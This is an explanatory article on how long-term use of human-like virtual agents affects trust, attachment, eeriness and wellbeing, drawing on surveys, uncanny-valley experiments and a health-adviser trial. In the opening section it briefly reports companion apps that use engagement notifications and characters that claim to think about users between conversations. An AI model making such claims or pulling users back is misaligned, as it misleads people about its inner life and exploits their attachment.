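# Psychological effects of human-like virtual agents over long-term use

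## What makes an agent human-like, and how long-term effects are measured

A virtual agent is a computer program that converses with a person in text or speech, sometimes through a visible figure. Some agents give health advice or teach languages. Others are AI companions, which people use for friendship, emotional support or romance. Many users now return to the same agent for months or years, so researchers want to know how repeated contact with something that looks, sounds or behaves like a person affects the user's trust, attachments, expectations and wellbeing.

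xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, launched a much-discussed example in July 2025. Engadget, in *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'*, described two animated characters for paying subscribers: Ani, an anime-style young woman, and Rudy, a rude red panda. Both move on the screen and talk aloud. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, tested the companions between November 2025 and January 2026. In Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), the testers describe a relationship level that rises as the user spends time talking, and notifications that invite the user back. Replika, an older companion app, joins a face to a memory. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five companion apps and found that Replika's animated avatar lives in a room that the user can furnish.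 The app also keeps a "diary" for the character, which adds to the impression that it stays active while the app is closed.

Estimates of how common such use is depend heavily on the question asked. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives the best-known recent figure, 27% of American adults who use the internet. It counted anyone who had used a language model in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. In this group, 66% had used AI to entertain themselves and 9% for romantic chat. YouGov questioned 1,000 of these users in May 2026. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 31% considered their chatbot a friend and 37% agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI. Axios' *AI companions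 are filling the human connection gaps* reports a wider gap in a survey in the United States and Britain. Nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience of chatbots for companionship, but fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond, and that was the highest share of any age group. None of these figures is specific to human-like agents, since they include users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, which has no face and which 83% had used in the Elon survey.

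### Four kinds of human-likeness

An agent can resemble a person in its appearance (face, body and movement), voice, behaviour or apparent mind. Behaviour here means how it takes turns, shows warmth or follows up on earlier remarks. Apparent mind is harder to define and covers signs of an inner life, such as stated feelings or a shared past. For instance, Common Sense Media's testers received messages in which Grok companions claimed to think about the user between conversations. The categories overlap, since remembering a birthday is behaviour that a user may also take as a sign of caring. Anthropomorphism, by contrast, happens in the user, who attributes feelings, intentions or other human traits to the agent, whatever its design.

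Companies can make an agent more human-like in one way without changing the others. In July 2026 OpenAI released a voice system that listens and speaks at the same time. It can murmur "mhmm" while the user talks and stay quiet while the user thinks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). This made the voice and behaviour more human-like, but OpenAI did not add a face. xAI's Rudy talks like a human but has an animal's body. xAI's ordinary Grok chatbot gained a memory in April 2025, according to MacRumors' *Grok AI Chatbot Gains Memory Feature for Smarter, Personalized Chats* (2025), but Ani, who has a face and voice, lacked a persistent one that summer, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

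The distinction matters because the kinds have different effects. In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) showed people videos of an agent that was either a loudspeaker or a humanoid robot, with one of four voices of varying humanness. Body and voice each changed how human-like the agent seemed, but neither changed trust. This result contrasts with an earlier pooled analysis of 78 robot studies, cited in the paper, which found that human-likeness had a medium-sized positive effect on trust.

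An agent's behaviour may be part of what makes it seem human. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 58 people talked to a text chatbot instructed to be more or less warm and more or less competent, in every combination. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but competence did not. Competence affected trust far more than warmth did. A designer who makes an agent both warmer and more competent may therefore see trust rise for reasons that have little to do with how human it seems. The experiment measured only first impressions.

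### Why people respond socially to machines

People thank and confide in software even when they know it is software. In *Computers are social actors*, Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994) proposed that users apply social rules without reflection to computers that give social cues. A famous experiment tested whether people are polite to computers, since they usually answer more kindly when someone asks about their own performance than when a third party asks. Students took a lesson and a test on a desktop computer, which then displayed praise for its own teaching. Students who rated the lesson on the same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, while those who rated it on an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5. Each group had ten students.

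Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both rooms. Heyselaar attributes this to a novelty effect, a reaction to something new that weakens with familiarity. A computer that commented on its own work was strange in the early 1990s and ordinary by 2022. If so, reactions to talking avatars may also fade. The replication is inconclusive, however. Heyselaar concedes that participants may have been polite in both rooms because they assumed the two computers shared data. A text-only desktop computer also gives far weaker social cues than a chatbot, which is one reason *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* still predicts the effect with chatbots. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* raises the possibility that long experience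 teaches people habits specific to machines, which gradually replace the ones they learned from dealing with people.

According to *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, telling users that they are talking to an AI may change how they interpret its face and voice, but does not remove those cues. Users can know that the agent is an AI and still feel social presence, the sense of being with another social being.

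Some people are more likely than others to see a mind in a machine. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) review evidence on the role of loneliness. In one experiment, psychologists told some participants that they were the type to end up alone, and those participants then attributed more mind to artificial agents. However, another team found that attachment anxiety (worry about being abandoned) predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did, and people who have been lonely for years may distrust others and make less effort to connect. If people who want company both see more mind in an agent and use it more, long-term differences between heavy and light users may partly reflect differences that existed before they used it.

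Older research on media offers another explanation. Viewers can come to feel that they know a television presenter who has never heard of them, and researchers call such one-sided bonds parasocial. Rauh and colleagues apply the term to companion apps. It fits imperfectly because a companion, unlike a presenter, replies to the user at any hour. Concern still runs only from the user to the companion, though not every user sees it that way. In the Elon survey, 36% of companion users agreed that AI cares about their wellbeing.

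### Trust, attachment, expectations and wellbeing

Trust is confidence in an agent's ability and intentions. Researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires, which differ. Haresamudram and colleagues used one set of questions designed to measure trust in people (competence, benevolence, integrity) and another for trust in technology (functionality, helpfulness, reliability). Reliance is acting on what the agent says. Researchers have to observe it, for example by checking whether people change an answer after the agent's advice.

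Stated trust and reliance can differ for ordinary reasons. Someone may doubt a chatbot but follow its advice because a doctor's appointment is three weeks away, or trust it and never need its advice. In the Elon survey, only 46% of companion users had "complete" or "a lot" of trust in the information and advice they got from AI, yet 67% had used it for advice on health, fitness or lifestyle. If all 1,000 answered both questions, at least 21% sought such advice without a high level of trust. Because people can seek advice without following it, these figures show a gap between trust and use but only suggest one between trust and reliance.

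Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness and comfort from a particular partner and is distressed by its loss. Questionnaires adapted from research on human relationships cover several markers of it. Researchers can also observe whether people return unprompted and what they do when the agent changes or disappears. The 37% who expected to feel a loss were answering a hypothetical question, and people do not always predict their own grief well. Emotional dependence is a narrower term that applies when relying on an agent for emotional needs causes distress or harm. A user who is fond of an agent but sleeps, works and sees friends as before is not emotionally dependent on it.

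Expectations are a person's beliefs about what an agent can do and how it will behave. Users may also come to expect the same of other people, such as a friend being as patient as a chatbot. Researchers ask users to rate their expectations before first use and again later, or interview them and compare the accounts. Behaviour gives indirect evidence, because a user who stops asking an agent for something has probably learnt that it cannot do it.

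Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going psychologically and socially. A common measure is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which Guingrich and Graziano used in its 20-item form. Respondents rate statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone" from 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 60. Other scales cover mood or satisfaction with one's relationships. Time spent with other people is a behavioural measure, and if it fell as use of the agent grew, that would suggest social displacement. Feeling better after a chat is a separate, short-term effect. In the Elon survey, 77% often or sometimes felt better, but a person can enjoy a chat every evening and still become lonelier over a year.

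### Study designs

In a single-session experiment, researchers can vary one feature and hold the rest fixed, as Haresamudram and colleagues did with body and voice. But every participant is meeting the agent for the first time, when the novelty effect is strongest.

A longitudinal study involves repeated sessions with the same people, which show whether a first reaction lasts. Without a comparison group, however, a decline could be due to the agent, boredom with the questionnaires or approaching exams. Guingrich and Graziano describe three earlier chatbot studies, each lasting three to five weeks, only one of which had a control group.

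A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, which makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a reliable difference at the end is due to the assignment. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people either to text with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika differs from a word game in conversation, memory and personality, so this trial tests a companion chatbot as a whole and does not isolate the effect of any one human-like feature.

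To isolate the effect of one human-like feature, researchers have to keep the rest of the agent the same. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) describes software built for this purpose. It adds a moving avatar to a commercial voice service without changing the voice or how the service generates replies. Even then, a user who sees a face may speak differently and so receive different answers. Researchers therefore measure the total effect of the face, including any change in the conversation.

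Trials rarely last long, and participants do not choose their agent. In a panel survey, researchers question the same people at intervals about their ordinary lives, without assigning them anything, for a year or more if funds allow. The Elon survey is not a panel, because each person answered once. A natural experiment uses an event that the researchers did not arrange. When Replika's makers removed its erotic role-play, and when OpenAI introduced GPT-5, researchers could compare users' reactions before and after. Such events affect bonds that took months to form and that no one could ethically break for a study. But they also tend to change several features of an agent at once.

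### Effect sizes, coefficients and causes

Researchers call a result statistically significant when a difference that large would be unlikely if there were no true effect. The word does not mean large or important. For that the reader needs an effect size, and a common one is Cohen's d:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With a d of 0.5, the average member of one group scores higher than about 69% of the other group. Heyselaar's replication found a d of −0.03, which is close to zero. Detecting small effects requires large samples. Heyselaar calculated that 128 people were necessary for an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect, so a small study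 may find no significant effect only because it had too few participants to detect one.

Surveys more often produce a standardised coefficient. This is the average difference in the outcome, in standard deviations, between people who are one standard deviation apart on another variable, such as hours of use, after adjusting for the other factors in the analysis. Suppose the coefficient linking use to loneliness is 0.10, and loneliness scores on a 60-point scale have a standard deviation of 12 points. People whose use is one standard deviation above average would then score 1.2 points higher, on average, than people with average use, a difference few would notice in themselves.

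Mediation means that one variable affects another through a third. Guingrich and Graziano proposed that people who want social connection anthropomorphise a chatbot more, and that this in turn increases its impact on their social lives. The indirect effect is usually calculated by multiplying the two links. As an invented example, if a one standard deviation increase in desire for connection goes with a 0.4 standard deviation increase in anthropomorphism, and a one standard deviation increase in anthropomorphism goes with a 0.5 standard deviation increase in impact, the indirect effect is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. This calculation does not establish that desire for connection affects impact through anthropomorphism. Their trial randomly assigned who used Replika but not who anthropomorphised it, so some other trait could explain both links.

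Measuring people twice does not rule out other causes. In a panel study, heavier companion use in January might predict greater loneliness in July, even after researchers adjust for loneliness in January. The use may have caused the loneliness, but a break-up in December could also have sent someone to the app at once and left them lonelier only by summer, when the couple's shared friends had drifted away. Comparing each person with their own usual level accounts for lasting differences such as shyness, but not for events such as the break-up.

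## Near-human robots met more than once: does the eerie feeling fade?

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori drew a graph of how people might react to artificial figures. Affinity, roughly how drawn people feel to a figure, rises as figures become more human-like, from industrial robots to toy robots and beyond. Just short of full human likeness, it drops below zero and people get a cold, eerie feeling. It then rises to its highest point for a healthy human. The drop is the uncanny valley, and Mori expected movement to deepen it. Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022) point out in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* that Mori based the curve on his own experience and conjecture. It attracted little research for decades.

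Mori's graph of the uncanny valley has no time axis, so it doesn't predict whether someone who talks to the same android every day for a year will stop noticing what is wrong with its face. Most later experiments don't answer this either, because they record reactions to a picture or a short video.

Researchers also disagree about what the vertical axis of Mori's graph measures. Mori called it *shinwakan*, a word he coined, which has been translated as familiarity, affinity or likeability. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, reject familiarity because the bottom of the valley is negative, and nothing can be less familiar than something entirely new. They also distinguish eeriness from a lack of warmth. A viewer may feel warmly toward the train conductor in the film *The Polar Express* and still find the animation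 uncanny. Researchers therefore need to ask about liking and eeriness separately, and in the main experiment on repeated meetings the two followed different patterns over time.

### Why a near-human figure might seem eerie

The mismatch explanation is that the eerie feeling comes from features that do not belong together, such as artificial eyes in an otherwise human face. The category ambiguity explanation is that viewers find it unpleasant not to know whether the figure is a person or a machine. If ambiguity is the cause, eeriness should peak at the boundary between robot and human and weaken on either side. If mismatch is the cause, an obvious robot with one wrong feature should also be eerie, even though nobody would mistake it for a person.

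Strait, Floerke and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Uncanny*, tested both accounts with 60 photographs. The 72 participants saw each photograph for up to 12 seconds and could press a button to dismiss it. Some photographs showed figures with an odd feature, such as a robot with a mechanical body and a realistic human head, or a person with a bionic arm. Others showed ambiguous figures, which were either androids that are hard to tell from people or people wearing black contact lenses that cover the whole visible eye. In a pretest, 30 other people miscategorised the ambiguous figures 32% of the time and the odd-featured ones only 4% of the time, so the two sets differed as intended. Both sets provoked more aversion than typical robots and typical people did, and the odd-featured figures provoked more than the ambiguous ones. However, reactions to a bionic arm may partly reflect attitudes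 towards disability. Diel and colleagues cite another experiment that counts against the ambiguity account, in which familiarity ratings rose from avatar through ambiguous blend to human, with no dip at the boundary.

In 2012, the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed another explanation, that a machine becomes uncanny when it seems capable of conscious experience, which people do not expect of machines. Two online experiments in a doctoral dissertation by Grundke, with 335 and 536 participants, loosely fit this idea. Participants found it eerie when robots could read human minds, but they were less averse to robots that read emotions, as people routinely do with each other. On this account, an agent could be eerie because of what it seems to know or feel, whatever its face looks like. In another recent dissertation, *Perceiving Artificial Agents*, Ratajczyk still treats the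 causes and even the shape of the uncanny valley as debated.

Many things are creepy without being nearly human, or for reasons that have nothing to do with it, corpses and zombies among them. A researcher who picks an eerie robot and then declares that it lies in the valley has argued in a circle. Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, set out the criteria that earlier reviewers proposed to prevent this. The strictest version requires:

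- figures at five or more points between artificial and human
- independent ratings of how human-like each figure is
- a direct measure of eeriness
- a dip between the halfway point and full human-likeness that departs reliably from a straight line.

A looser standard accepts three levels of human-likeness, provided that people react badly to the nearly human figures and not to morbid or unfamiliar ones. An experiment with two robots cannot show an uncanny valley by either standard, but it can show whether an android that people find eerie at first becomes less so, which matters more for long-term use.

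### The reaction at first sight

Experiments on first impressions do, on the whole, find the effect. Diel and colleagues pooled 247 effect sizes from 72 studies. They used Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples:

g = d × (1 − 3 / (4 × df − 1))

Here df, the degrees of freedom, is slightly below the number of participants. The correction reduces the effect size by about 9% in a ten-person study and about 1% in a study of 64 people. The pooled effect was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.22), which is large by the usual convention. Less precise studies tended to report bigger effects, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. When Diel and colleagues dropped the 66 least precise effects, the average fell to 0.68, which is still above medium.

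Where Diel and colleagues could separate the two sides of the valley, the effect was 1.34 between nearly human figures and real people, but only 0.64 between nearly human figures and plainly artificial ones. The smaller effect applies to a designer choosing between a cartoon face and an almost realistic one, since a real human is not an option. Many of the pictures were also deliberately made to look wrong, and distorted faces gave the largest effect, 1.46. Only three studies chose pictures of existing robots and characters by a fixed standard. Their average effect was 0.82, but with so few results the confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.77, which includes zero.

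Mara and colleagues looked only at real robots, which participants had met in person or seen in photographs, videos or virtual reality, and excluded blended images, drawings and virtual characters. They pooled 131 evaluations from 49 studies with 3,556 participants, all using the same questionnaire. Liking rose with human-likeness and levelled off about three quarters of the way along the scale. They could not say whether it then drops, because hardly any robot had an average human-likeness rating above 3.5 out of 5, which is about where the valley would begin if real robots have one. The median rating was 2.61, and a third of the ratings concerned a single model, the small humanoid NAO. They also found that movement made robots seem more human-like without making them less likeable, contrary to Mori's guess, though few of the robots in their data were motionless.

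Users of companion apps see avatars on a screen, not robots. *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) pooled 13 studies with 2,343 participants that compared avatars of high, medium and low realism. It is a network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons. For example, if some studies compare high with low realism and others compare low with medium, the method can use those results to estimate the difference between high and medium.

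Participants found highly realistic avatars more trustworthy than low-realism ones, which were mostly cartoons or sketches, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046, where the usual limit is 0.05). Medium realism did not differ reliably from either. Tao and colleagues had only five studies of eeriness. Medium-realism avatars ranked as the eeriest, scoring 74.5 out of 100 against 44.7 for high realism and 30.9 for low. This score measures how consistently one option ranks above the others, not how far above. None of the differences in eeriness was statistically significant, so Tao and colleagues go too far when they conclude that medium realism provoked the strongest eeriness. Their medium category also fits Mori's valley poorly, because it covers avatars with human proportions but stylised or blurred detail, whereas Mori had almost perfect copies in mind.

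### Three conversations in one hour

Psychologists have two reasons to expect an eerie feeling to weaken. People tend to like a neutral thing more after meeting it repeatedly (mere exposure), and strong reactions, pleasant or unpleasant, weaken with repetition (habituation). If habituation is at work, the eerier of two robots should lose more of its eeriness, because people react to it more strongly at first, and the gap between the robots should narrow. But more contact with a human acquaintance can also deepen an initial dislike.

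In *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues (2015) examined this question with live robots and 58 students in Japan. Each student met either Geminoid HI-2, an android copy of a real man, or Robovie R2, which has a head and hands but is plainly a machine. The researchers gave both robots the same synthetic, child-like voice and jerky movements. These suit Robovie but clash with the android's adult male body, a mismatch the researchers chose to make sure the android would seem eerie.

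After watching a 15-second video of the robot, each student talked to it three times and filled in questionnaires behind a screen after each conversation. The first conversation was small talk, with neutral questions like whether it was cold that day. In the other two, the robot interviewed the student, once for a job as an engineer and once for a job as a bank manager. A hidden operator controlled the robot's reactions. The friendly version nodded, sometimes with a murmur of agreement, while the unfriendly version shook its head or said a rather rude Japanese expression of indifference. The procedure took about an hour, so the meetings were only minutes apart.

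Average eeriness fell from 3.25 on a five-point scale after the first conversation to 3.11 after the third. The drop is about a quarter of a standard deviation and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08). Złotowski and colleagues conclude that repetition by itself reduces eeriness, but the evidence is weak. They had no group that answered the same questions repeatedly without meeting the robot again. A reaction-time test meant to detect eeriness without asking about it showed no change, though they suspect that it measured associations with robots in general.

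Students rated the android eerier overall than the machine-like Robovie, at 3.31 against 3.01, and the gap did not reliably narrow. By the end, the android's rating had fallen to about where Robovie's had started, but Robovie's had fallen too. With about 29 students per robot, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in how fast the two ratings fell.

Liking depended far more on how the robot behaved. After the small talk, the friendly and unfriendly robots were liked equally. After the first job interview, the friendly ones scored 3.86 and the unfriendly ones 2.93, and a clear difference remained after the second. Most of this difference came from Robovie, which averaged 4.15 when friendly and 3.26 when unfriendly. Friendliness did not significantly increase liking for the android, although the evidence that its effect differed between the two robots was marginal (p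 = 0.07). Robovie was reliably liked more than the android after the first conversation, but not after the later ones. The difference in liking between the robots therefore shrank within the hour, while the difference in eeriness remained. Across participants, liking and eeriness ratings were barely correlated (−0.13).

The experiment compared an android whose voice and movements didn't fit its appearance with a consistent machine, rather than two robots that differed clearly in human likeness. The students rated the android only slightly more human-like than Robovie, at 2.47 against 2.17, probably because of its voice and movements. The android also has a stern expression, while Robovie has a big, childlike head. Złotowski and colleagues acknowledge that an android with a fitting voice and smoother movements might have lost more of its eeriness over the hour.

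### Three sessions, days apart

Paetzel, Perugia and Castellano left more time between meetings. In *The persistence of first impressions* (2021), 49 people played a geography game with a robot in three sessions, three to ten days apart. Their judgement of its competence settled first, and their sense of threat fluctuated most. The researchers also found evidence that differences between more and less human-like versions of the robot persisted from session to session.

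*I Can See it in Your Eyes* (Perugia, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues, 2021) gives fuller results from what appears to be the same experiment, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation. It reports on 52 students at Uppsala University in Sweden. The robot, Furhat, is a head with a translucent mask and a projector inside that casts an animated face onto the mask. The researchers could change the face and keep everything else the same, which made the comparison cleaner than the one between Geminoid and Robovie. Each student saw one of three faces in all three sessions: one made from a photograph of a person, one from a picture of a mechanical robot with visible screws, or a blend of the two.

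Discomfort, the closest measure to eeriness in this experiment, fell from 2.02 on a seven-point scale after the first session to 1.77 after the second and 1.64 after the third. Perceived threat also fell. Neither measure differed between the faces, with average discomfort at 1.82 for both the human and mechanical faces and 1.79 for the blend. The researchers had expected the blend to be the uncanny one because it had caused more discomfort than the other two in an earlier study.

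Students liked the human face better than the blend, at 3.68 against 2.87 out of 5, and thought it warmer and more competent than either alternative. These gaps showed no sign of closing over the three sessions. The study cannot show whether an eerie face stays eerier than others, because no face was eerier to begin with. The face with the lasting advantage was also the most human-like, the opposite of what happened with Geminoid.

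Other things besides familiarity also changed between sessions. The average game score rose from about 23 points to 28 and then 31, and the robot brought up countries and facts from earlier conversations. Students may have grown more comfortable because the game was going well, or because a robot that remembered their travel plans seemed friendlier. A comparison group that played with a new robot each time would have helped separate these possibilities.

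### How discomfort can fall while a difference lasts

People's discomfort with human-like agents can fall over time even if some agents remain eerier than others. Suppose one group meets an android three times, another meets a machine-like robot three times, and both rate eeriness from 1 to 5. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Meeting 1 | Meeting 2 | Meeting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
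| Machine-like robot | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Average of the two | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both groups have become more comfortable, but the android is still rated one point eerier than the machine. The gap narrows only if the android's rating falls further than the machine's, so researchers subtract the machine's fall from the android's. In the table, (4.0 − 3.2) − (3.0 − 2.2) = 0, so the gap has not changed. If the android's rating had dropped to 2.4 by the third meeting, the result would be (4.0 − 2.4) − (3.0 − 2.2) = 0.8, and the gap would have shrunk from 1.0 to 0.2.

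For most users, who have one agent at a time, the fall from 4.0 to 3.2 is what matters, but a company choosing a face for a new product needs to know about the gap between faces. Ratings at the bottom of the scale can also mislead, because a robot rated 1 cannot improve and any rival that does will seem to catch up with it. The Uppsala students reported discomfort of about 2 from the start, on a scale that begins at 1, which left little room for differences between faces.

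### Gaze, manner and earlier exposure

Questionnaires interrupt a conversation, and people may remember their previous answers. Perugia and colleagues therefore also had the students wear eye-tracking glasses during two-minute chats before and after each game. The meaning of a long look was not clear in advance, because people look more at those they like but also stare at unusual faces. In one earlier study, people looked more at an android's eyes than at a real girl's.

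In Uppsala, students who looked at the robot less during the chat after the game reported more discomfort and threat and liked it less. The relationship was weak, with gaze accounting for about 5% of the variation in discomfort. It is also less certain than it seems, because the analysis treats 134 records from some 50 students as if each came from a different person.

In the first session, the share of time that students spent looking at the robot dropped from 73% before the game to 58% after it. In the third session it barely changed, from 69% to 68%. Perugia and colleagues interpret this as a sign that students were getting used to the robot. The rise in gaze after the game, from 58% in the first session to 68% in the third, fits the fall in discomfort. But gaze before the game fell slightly over the same period, and the type of face did not affect gaze before or after the game, so the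 gaze data support the questionnaire results modestly at best.

An agent's manner may reduce eeriness as much as repeated meetings do. In *The Influence of Robot Personality on the Development of Uncanny Feelings* (Paetzel-Prusmann, Perugia and Castellano, 2021), visitors to a science museum played a geography game with the robot Furhat, which was either optimistic and encouraging or impatient and provocative. The results suggest that uncanny feelings weaken when people find the robot agreeable, emotionally stable and conscientious. This agrees with the Japanese experiment, in which the unfriendly robots scored higher for eeriness than the friendly ones (3.30 against 3.03). Paetzel's doctoral thesis, *The Novelty in the Uncanny*, adds that even a brief interaction lowers uncanny feelings compared with first sight, and that further meetings can lower them again. Some of the fading may therefore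 happen within the first few minutes. If so, experiments with photographs exaggerate what people feel by the end of a first conversation.

One study seems to point the other way, though it did not test whether people get used to a particular android by meeting it again. Strait (2018), in *Conceptualization and Validation of a Novel Protocol for Investigating the Uncanny Valley*, had 71 people do a simple task with a robot or a human partner before they looked at photographs of 60 robots and people. They still rated the most human-like robots eeriest, at 6.29 on average against 2.87 for humans. They also ended 66% of their encounters with those robots because they felt unnerved, compared with 37% for the least human-like robots and 13% for humans. Strait concludes that exposure does not affect the aversion. However, the robots that people met beforehand had low or moderate human-likeness,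 and the photographs showed other machines, so the result suggests only that one meeting with such a robot does not prepare people for androids in general.

### From robots and pictures to video avatars

If eeriness damages trust, eeriness that fades slowly could matter a good deal in health or education. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that measured both eeriness and trust. Many found that people trust uncanny agents less, while others found no effect. The outcome seems to depend on whether people see or hear the agent, whether its face, voice and behaviour fit together, and what kind of interaction they have with it. The review cannot show how often near-human agents are eerie, because it included experimental comparisons only if they had produced the expected reaction.

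Most of the 53 studies also relied on people's own reports of trust, which may differ from how much they actually rely on an agent. Alipour and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp (2019) in which people reported more trust in an agent when it looked more human, but whether they trusted its advice in practice depended mainly on how good the advice was. The trust ratings that Tao and colleagues pooled may also differ from actual reliance.

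In 42 of the 53 studies, participants just looked at images, watched videos or read transcripts. Only four used a virtual agent that responded visually in real time, as a video avatar does. The older results may not carry over to avatars unchanged, because avatars can have timing faults that photographs can't. An avatar's lips can lag behind its voice, or its face can stay blank while it makes a sympathetic noise. The latest voice systems can murmur while the user talks. On a stiff face, that could produce the kind of mismatch that Złotowski and colleagues built into their android, but on a well-animated face it could have the opposite effect. An avatar on a phone may also be less threatening than a robot in the same room.

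The uncanny valley is probably irrelevant to some popular companions, such as the animated Grok characters Ani and Rudy, because they do not come close to passing for a person. The research is more relevant to photorealistic avatars, but the longest experiment on them described here covered three sessions over about two weeks. Researchers cannot easily learn from surveys of long-term users whether eeriness fades over longer periods, because people who find an avatar's face repellent will mostly stop using it. Those who remain after a year may report little eeriness even if it never faded for anyone. To find out, researchers would have to recruit people before they first see the avatar and keep surveying them even if they stop using it.

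Repeated contact may also affect the eeriness of an agent's apparent mind differently from that of its face. People can get used to odd eyes or a stiff mouth because these stay the same from day to day, but an agent with a memory gathers more information about its user every month. If users react as Grundke's participants did, a companion that correctly guesses an unspoken worry could become eerier with use, even if its face has become familiar.

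## Laura and other health advisers: agents designed to build a relationship

The robot experiments varied a face or a body and lasted about two weeks at most. In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005), Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard kept an agent's face the same and varied how it treated people, in near-daily conversations over a month. They called it a relational agent, meaning a program designed to build a long-term social and emotional relationship with its user. They cited Clippit, the animated assistant in Microsoft Office, as a cautionary example. They assumed it did well in short tests, since Microsoft released it, but many people came to loathe it after repeated contact.

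Bickmore and Picard's own agent, Laura, was an animated woman with a synthetic voice who gave exercise advice on home computers. Users mostly replied by choosing a phrase from a menu, because software of the time could not follow free speech well enough for small talk. The researchers scripted a conversation for each of 30 days. The program stored users' answers, so if someone said they liked exercising with a friend, it might ask about that in a later session. The researchers phased in Laura's relational behaviours over the first seven conversations, because in psychotherapy the working relationship between therapist and client tends to level off after about seven sessions.

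They made two versions of Laura, which differed as follows.

| Behaviour | Relational Laura | Comparison Laura |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | Daily | None |
| Empathy when the user feels bad | Daily | None |
| References to past and future sessions and the time apart | Daily | None |
| Humour | Frequent | None |
| Talk about how the relationship is going | Frequent | Minimal |
| Form of address | As to a friend | As to a stranger |
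| Politeness | Suggests closeness | Suggests distance |
| Body language | Warm and close | Reserved |

Both versions had the same face and ran the same exercise programme, including daily goals, praise for meeting them and help with obstacles. The trial therefore tested relational behaviour rather than appearance, although the animation differed. The relational Laura appeared closer to the user, nodded and gestured more, and looked at the user more often. All eight behaviours changed together, so the trial cannot show which of them mattered.

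Laura expressed concern for users but didn't claim to have any other emotions or a personal history. In one joke, it said it would probably like Japanese food if it had a mouth.

### A month with Laura

The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in late 2002. *Establishing the computer–patient working alliance in automated health behavior change interventions* (Bickmore, Gruber and Picard, 2005) gives the fullest account of the procedure. The 101 people who started had an average age of 25, and 69% were students. The researchers randomly assigned them to the relational Laura, the comparison Laura or the same program with no agent. After a week, 33 people remained in the relational group, 27 in the comparison group and 31 in the group with no agent. A conversation took five to ten minutes, and most people used the program nearly every day.

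The main measure was the Working Alliance Inventory, a psychotherapy questionnaire about how well a client and a helper work together. One part covers their bond, meaning mutual trust and liking, and the others cover agreement on goals and tasks. This kind of bond is much weaker than attachment.

On day 7, users of the relational Laura rated the bond at 4.51 out of 7, against 4.30 for the comparison version. On day 27 the scores were 4.64 and 4.33. If friendliness had worked only through novelty, the difference should have shrunk, but it did not. Agreement on goals and tasks did not differ significantly between the versions. On single questions at day 27, users of the relational version were more inclined to believe that Laura liked them and was genuinely concerned about their welfare, but they were not reliably more confident that Laura could help them. Relational behaviour seems to have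 affected trust in the agent's intentions more than trust in its ability.

The evidence for the stronger bond is less solid than the published p-values suggest. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. The day 27 averages imply a Cohen's d of about 0.3, which would not be significant in a simple comparison of two groups this size, even with a one-tailed test. The reported p of 0.01 therefore presumably depends on an adjustment that neither paper describes.

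The effect on people's wish to continue was larger. On a four-point scale, users of the relational Laura averaged 2.52 on day 30 and users of the comparison version averaged 2.04, a d of about 0.5. Two weeks after the conversations ended, the averages were 2.62 and 2.04. At the last session, 69% of the relational group chose a farewell that said they would miss Laura, compared with 35% of the other group. Three people, all from the relational group, pleaded with the researchers to leave the system running. But Bickmore's group later reported that the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people talked to Laura during the month or in how many dropped out.

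The relational behaviours did not increase exercise either. In the final week, both groups with an agent did at least 30 minutes of activity on about 6.2 days, compared with 5.3 days for people without one. This difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06, one-tailed). It was clearer among the least active participants, at 5.7 days compared with 3.4, but the researchers chose this subgroup only after finding that many recruits already exercised enough. They also defined it partly by activity in the first week of the programme, which the agent could already have influenced. Two weeks after the programme ended, 63% of participants who completed the study were at or below their original level of activity, and the drop was steepest in the relational group.

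In interviews, several people said they felt responsible to Laura and guilty when they missed a goal. Most also said the conversations became repetitive, although the script had more than 1,000 different steps. One user of the comparison version could almost predict Laura's lines after six or seven days. Some lost motivation to work with the program as a result, and one no longer felt the need to impress Laura.

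### Varied dialogue and an invented life story

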